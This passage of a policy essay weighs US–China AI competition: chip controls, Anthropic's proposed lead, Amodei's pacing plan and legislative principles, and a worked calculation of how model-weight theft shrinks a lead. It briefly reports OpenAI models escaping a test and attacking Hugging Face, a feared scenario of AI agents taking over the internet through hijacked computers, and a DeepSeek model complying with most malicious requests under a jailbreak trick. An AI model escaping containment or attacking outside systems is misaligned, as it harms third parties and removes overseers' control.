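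China is probably closest to the last column today. Its laboratories build models some months behind the frontier, though with many foreign chips, and the leading American laboratories don't yet have security that could stop a state. But China could move to another column. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one laboratory to match the largest American training runs, not as many as the United States has overall. It judged that China could match a run on about 100,000 chips and possibly keep up as clusters grew to 300,000–500,000. But it expects a single frontier model to take millions of chips by 2030, so China could lose the ability to build at the frontier even while its chip industry grows. Better security at American laboratories could also stop it from stealing frontier models.

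### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

In May 2026, Anthropic proposed to "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It wanted the government to close the gaps in chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI.

This strategy works only if chips matter more than anything else the government can control. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The lead also has to compound, with more chips producing better models that help build their successors. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) described the same cycle in July 2025 and expected the gap to widen as chip controls took hold. It hasn't clearly widened since, which Anthropic blames on smuggling, rented chips and distillation.

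Anthropic also believes a long American lead would be safer. It says only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When an American government centre tried a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also worries that a close race would pressure companies to skip precautions and make governments hesitate to regulate. Someone with no strong view of China's government could accept that argument. But a lead over China doesn't remove the pressure American companies put on each other, and the incident that most alarmed Amodei this year came from OpenAI.

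The plan's biggest gap is that none of its three recommendations concerns protecting model weights from spies, although Anthropic works on that elsewhere. A 24-month lead is worth much less if a rival can steal the newest model.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September Amodei thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also shaken by the OpenAI models that had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He wrote that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and that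 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own staff, much as some banks have government supervisors on site. Anthropic committed to this alone and has since begun doing it.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
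- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators are useful against any rival. Coordination among democracies is riskier, because Beijing would simply see the other side slowing down. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that governance of such large risks can't be limited to one coalition, and calls for the United Nations to start work on verification before the next major leap in capability. Working through the UN would bring in more states, but it wouldn't make China's compliance any easier to check.

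Timing is a bigger problem. If American laboratories took an extra year for safety work while China kept its usual pace, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit. An extra two years would leave them 17 months behind. Amodei says that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice the American lead, but for a slowdown that long, this requires either China's cooperation or something close to the lead Anthropic proposed in May. Even a 24-month lead would shrink to 12 months after an extra year. Anthropic wants a long lead partly so that democracies can set the rules and bargain from strength, but any months used for safety work would no longer add to that strength.

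Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation in November:

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess frontier models when they begin training or internal use, because an unreleased model can also go wrong or be stolen |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed testers examine models, and the government can block a release or a training run |
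| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company check that its safety practices work |
| A speed limit | Companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one |
| Pacing | An agency holds back models whose abilities have outgrown their safety and security |

Parekh calls the power to block training "something close to a license to train". He also notes that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on research compute, because thresholds reward companies for making models safer. The thresholds would also make better security a condition of progress, which the May plan didn't do.

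Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version of the speed limit on itself. If it delayed three generations of models a year by the full 14 days each and had no effect on China, a seven-month lead would shrink by 42 days a year and last about five years. A lead of that size could therefore withstand a waiting period this short, though the wait would provide far less time than the year or two Amodei wants.

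Others object to who is proposing the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write and enforce the rules, and Amodei is asking Congress to do so. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", although OpenAI's leaders published their own call for shared limits within hours. Their proposal included no role for government and no means of enforcement.

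### Is slowing down a gift to China?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". Leavy argues that a country can win at AI either by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Leavy says China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months.

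These two ways of winning conflict. If an American company published its best model's weights, China would have them the same day, so the United States would give up its lead to win users. A company may have good commercial reasons to publish a weaker model. But someone who thinks that reaching superintelligence first decides everything should want the strongest models' weights kept secret, which means accepting some of the controls Leavy dislikes.

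Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind. One reason is that haste has already set OpenAI back weeks or months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose little time. The other is that, by his estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. In that case, the American laboratory could cut its research compute to 29% of the present amount and still keep up.

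Chinese laboratories have kept pace with American ones since 2023, but they had American work to follow. If the Americans slowed down and China drew closer, it would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. Pacing would therefore reduce the American lead by less than the simple subtraction suggests, though nobody knows how much less.

Milder safety rules would set the United States back even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the country back perhaps 1–2% in the race, compared with its tenfold advantage in compute. Losing 2% of its compute would set it back about three days, by the lag formula used earlier for chip controls. The essay is convincing about rules on testing and disclosure, but Amodei's pacing goes further because it would limit the speed of progress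 itself.

### Does the assumption mean that the United States must race?

If China will get frontier AI whatever anyone does, racing can only give the United States a lead, and its value depends on what the Americans do with that time. Getting from "they can't be stopped" to "we must race" therefore takes at least three more premises, and people often leave them all out.

Racing makes sense as a strategy only if the lead lasts. If chips produce better models and better models speed up research, racing now could make the lead permanent. The record since 2023 doesn't show that happening yet, although it may as AI takes over more of the research. If Chinese laboratories can always follow a few months behind, the race has no natural end, and American companies have to keep accepting its dangers just to maintain that small lead.

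A lead also has to bring safety or power. It brings safety only if someone uses it to slow down at the dangerous moments or to prepare defences. A country that always develops AI as fast as it can because a rival is behind it never gets to do either.

Power is harder to judge. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the common story that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins. Anthropic, which wants a long lead, also warns that calling the competition a race falsely suggests a "finish line". It ranks model quality as the most important factor but accepts that China could gain the advantage with slightly worse models if it put them to use faster.

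RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts more weight on the total amount of compute, 77% of which it placed in the United States and 12% in China. The larger total also lets the United States try more approaches and serve more foreign customers. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine units of compute for every Chinese unit. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. The United States would then keep much of its power even if it lost a lead of a few months.

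The third premise, that the rival doesn't simply take each advance, is the one that "they can't be stopped" most directly undermines. If China will get frontier AI because its spies can steal anything, that is a reason to stop racing until that theft can be prevented, since a faster laboratory would only give the spies better models to steal. The belief that China can build its own models supports racing much better.

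### What is a lead worth if the rival can steal the model?

A simple calculation shows how much theft matters. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model seven months before China could build one as good, and there is a 50% chance that China steals it at once and can run it:

expected usable lead = (1 − chance of theft) × lead = 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 months

The 50% is only an assumption, and a real thief would need some time to copy the model and get it running. The same sum with other figures gives:

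| Chance of immediate theft | Usable part of a 7-month lead | Usable part of an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 months | 18 months |
| 20% | 5.6 months | 14.4 months |
| 50% | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 80% | 1.4 months | 3.6 months |

An 18-month lead, the middle of Anthropic's range, gives about as much usable lead at an 80% risk of theft as a seven-month lead does at 50%. Improving security can also add more usable lead than improving speed. If a laboratory with a seven-month lead cut its risk of theft from 50% to 20%, it would gain 2.1 months of usable lead. To gain as much through speed alone, it would have to get 4.2 months further ahead.

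Security can be worth having even if it slows the laboratory down. Suppose the laboratory delays its model by two months for those improvements. Its lead falls to five months, but with a 20% risk of theft it expects to keep four of them, up from 3.5 before. By this measure, a delay of up to about 2.6 months is worthwhile. Weaker improvements might not justify the delay. If two months of work reduced the risk only to 40%, the usable lead would fall to three months.

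The average hides an awkward fact for anyone who wants to spend the lead on safety, because the laboratory never actually has 3.5 months. It has either seven or none, and it may not know which. Suppose it stops for three months of safety work after finishing the model. If nobody has stolen the model, it is still four months ahead afterwards. If China has stolen it and carries on at the normal American speed, the laboratory ends up three months behind:

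expected lead after the pause = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5 months

Now suppose the laboratory takes the three-month pause before it finishes the model and uses it to improve both safety and security. If the risk of theft falls to 20%, the laboratory expects to be 2.6 months ahead (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−3)), and its chance of ending up behind falls from 50% to 20%. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats a theft as if it came before the pause, when a thief would start level. The example supports Parrack's argument that pacing can protect the lead by giving laboratories time to secure it. The order matters because a laboratory that builds first and improves its security later has already exposed the model it most wanted to protect.

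The result changes again if the thief can't do its own research. It would make no progress during the pause, so at worst the laboratory would be level with it. Slowing down is dangerous mainly when a rival can steal the model and then improve it.

### Preparing for wide access

If a capability will spread anyway, defenders can use the time before it does to prepare. Toner argued in 2025 that using this time, which she calls an adaptation buffer, is "more realistic and less authoritarian" than trying to stop the spread. Her argument assumes that these buffers are long enough to be useful and that defenders can do enough in that time.

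There is some evidence for both. Anthropic gave its hacking model Mythos Preview to selected partners before anyone else had a comparable model. Anthropic says Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Theft is also less of a threat to this kind of preparation than to a national lead. A spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep it from criminals, so the theft might barely shorten the time left to prepare against them.

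Pacing doesn't always give defenders more time after they first see a capability. Suppose an American laboratory would demonstrate a capability in January and another developer would match it with an open-weight model in July, which gives defenders six months. If the laboratory waits until April and the other developer depends on distilling its outputs, the open-weight model arrives in October and defenders still have six months. If the other developer can build the model unaided, it still arrives in July and defenders have only three months. To benefit from pacing in that case, defenders should start preparing before the demonstration.

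In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI's risks. They expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on models. If they are right, a few months' lead is worth less than racers think, as Ding's argument about slow adoption also implies.

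The same slowness is a problem for their remedy, resilience. A hospital or water company takes years to change, whereas a few skilled hackers with a new model can attack it next week. Slow institutions may therefore limit what a country gains from AI without limiting what an attacker can do with it. This makes it more important to start building resilience early, but it also makes resilience a poor substitute for keeping the most dangerous models secure.

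The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* goes further than either. It expects AI security to look more like fraud prevention than nuclear nonproliferation. Developers would make the systems they deploy harder to misuse and monitor how people use them. This would help against criminals who rent an American model, but not against a state that runs its own model without safeguards.

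Controls also have drawbacks. Bernardi and colleagues point out that restricting AI systems hinders beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These are reasons to save strict controls for a few very capable models.

### What makes sense against any rival

Better laboratory security helps in every column of the strategy table. It matters most against a rival that can only steal, but it also keeps a rival that can't steal today from learning how. The same measures help stop criminals and escaping AI systems. SL5 would be expensive, but SL4 would stop many thefts. Governments could start on the warnings and test attacks that Nevo suggests without waiting for a decision on how fast AI should advance.

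Embedded evaluators should slow laboratories down only a little, and they would give other companies, and perhaps one day other countries, some reason to believe a promise to slow down. They would have access similar to that of employees, so spies could try to recruit them too, and a laboratory would have to screen and monitor them as it does its own staff.

Critical infrastructure needs strengthening no matter who has frontier AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. An electricity company that depends on AI has to worry about model failures as well as attacks by AI. Manual backups and regular practice in using them would help with both, even if China never caught up.

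The United States and China also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. Brookings has held an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University since 2019, and in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of both delegations explore whether their governments could cooperate against this threat. Either government could warn the other about an attack without giving up its place in the competition. Research on verification is also worth funding, because it takes years and governments that wait until they want an agreement may find that they can't check compliance.

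The case for chip controls is less clear. They limit how many copies a rival can run, whether it builds its models or steals them. Amodei still supports them alongside pacing, and he backs the MATCH Act and two other bills on chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But chip controls also give China a reason to replace American technology and to distrust an American offer to slow down together. Whether they're worth it depends on how soon the most dangerous capabilities arrive and how much an agreement with Beijing matters, whereas a laboratory has good reason to protect its weights in any case.
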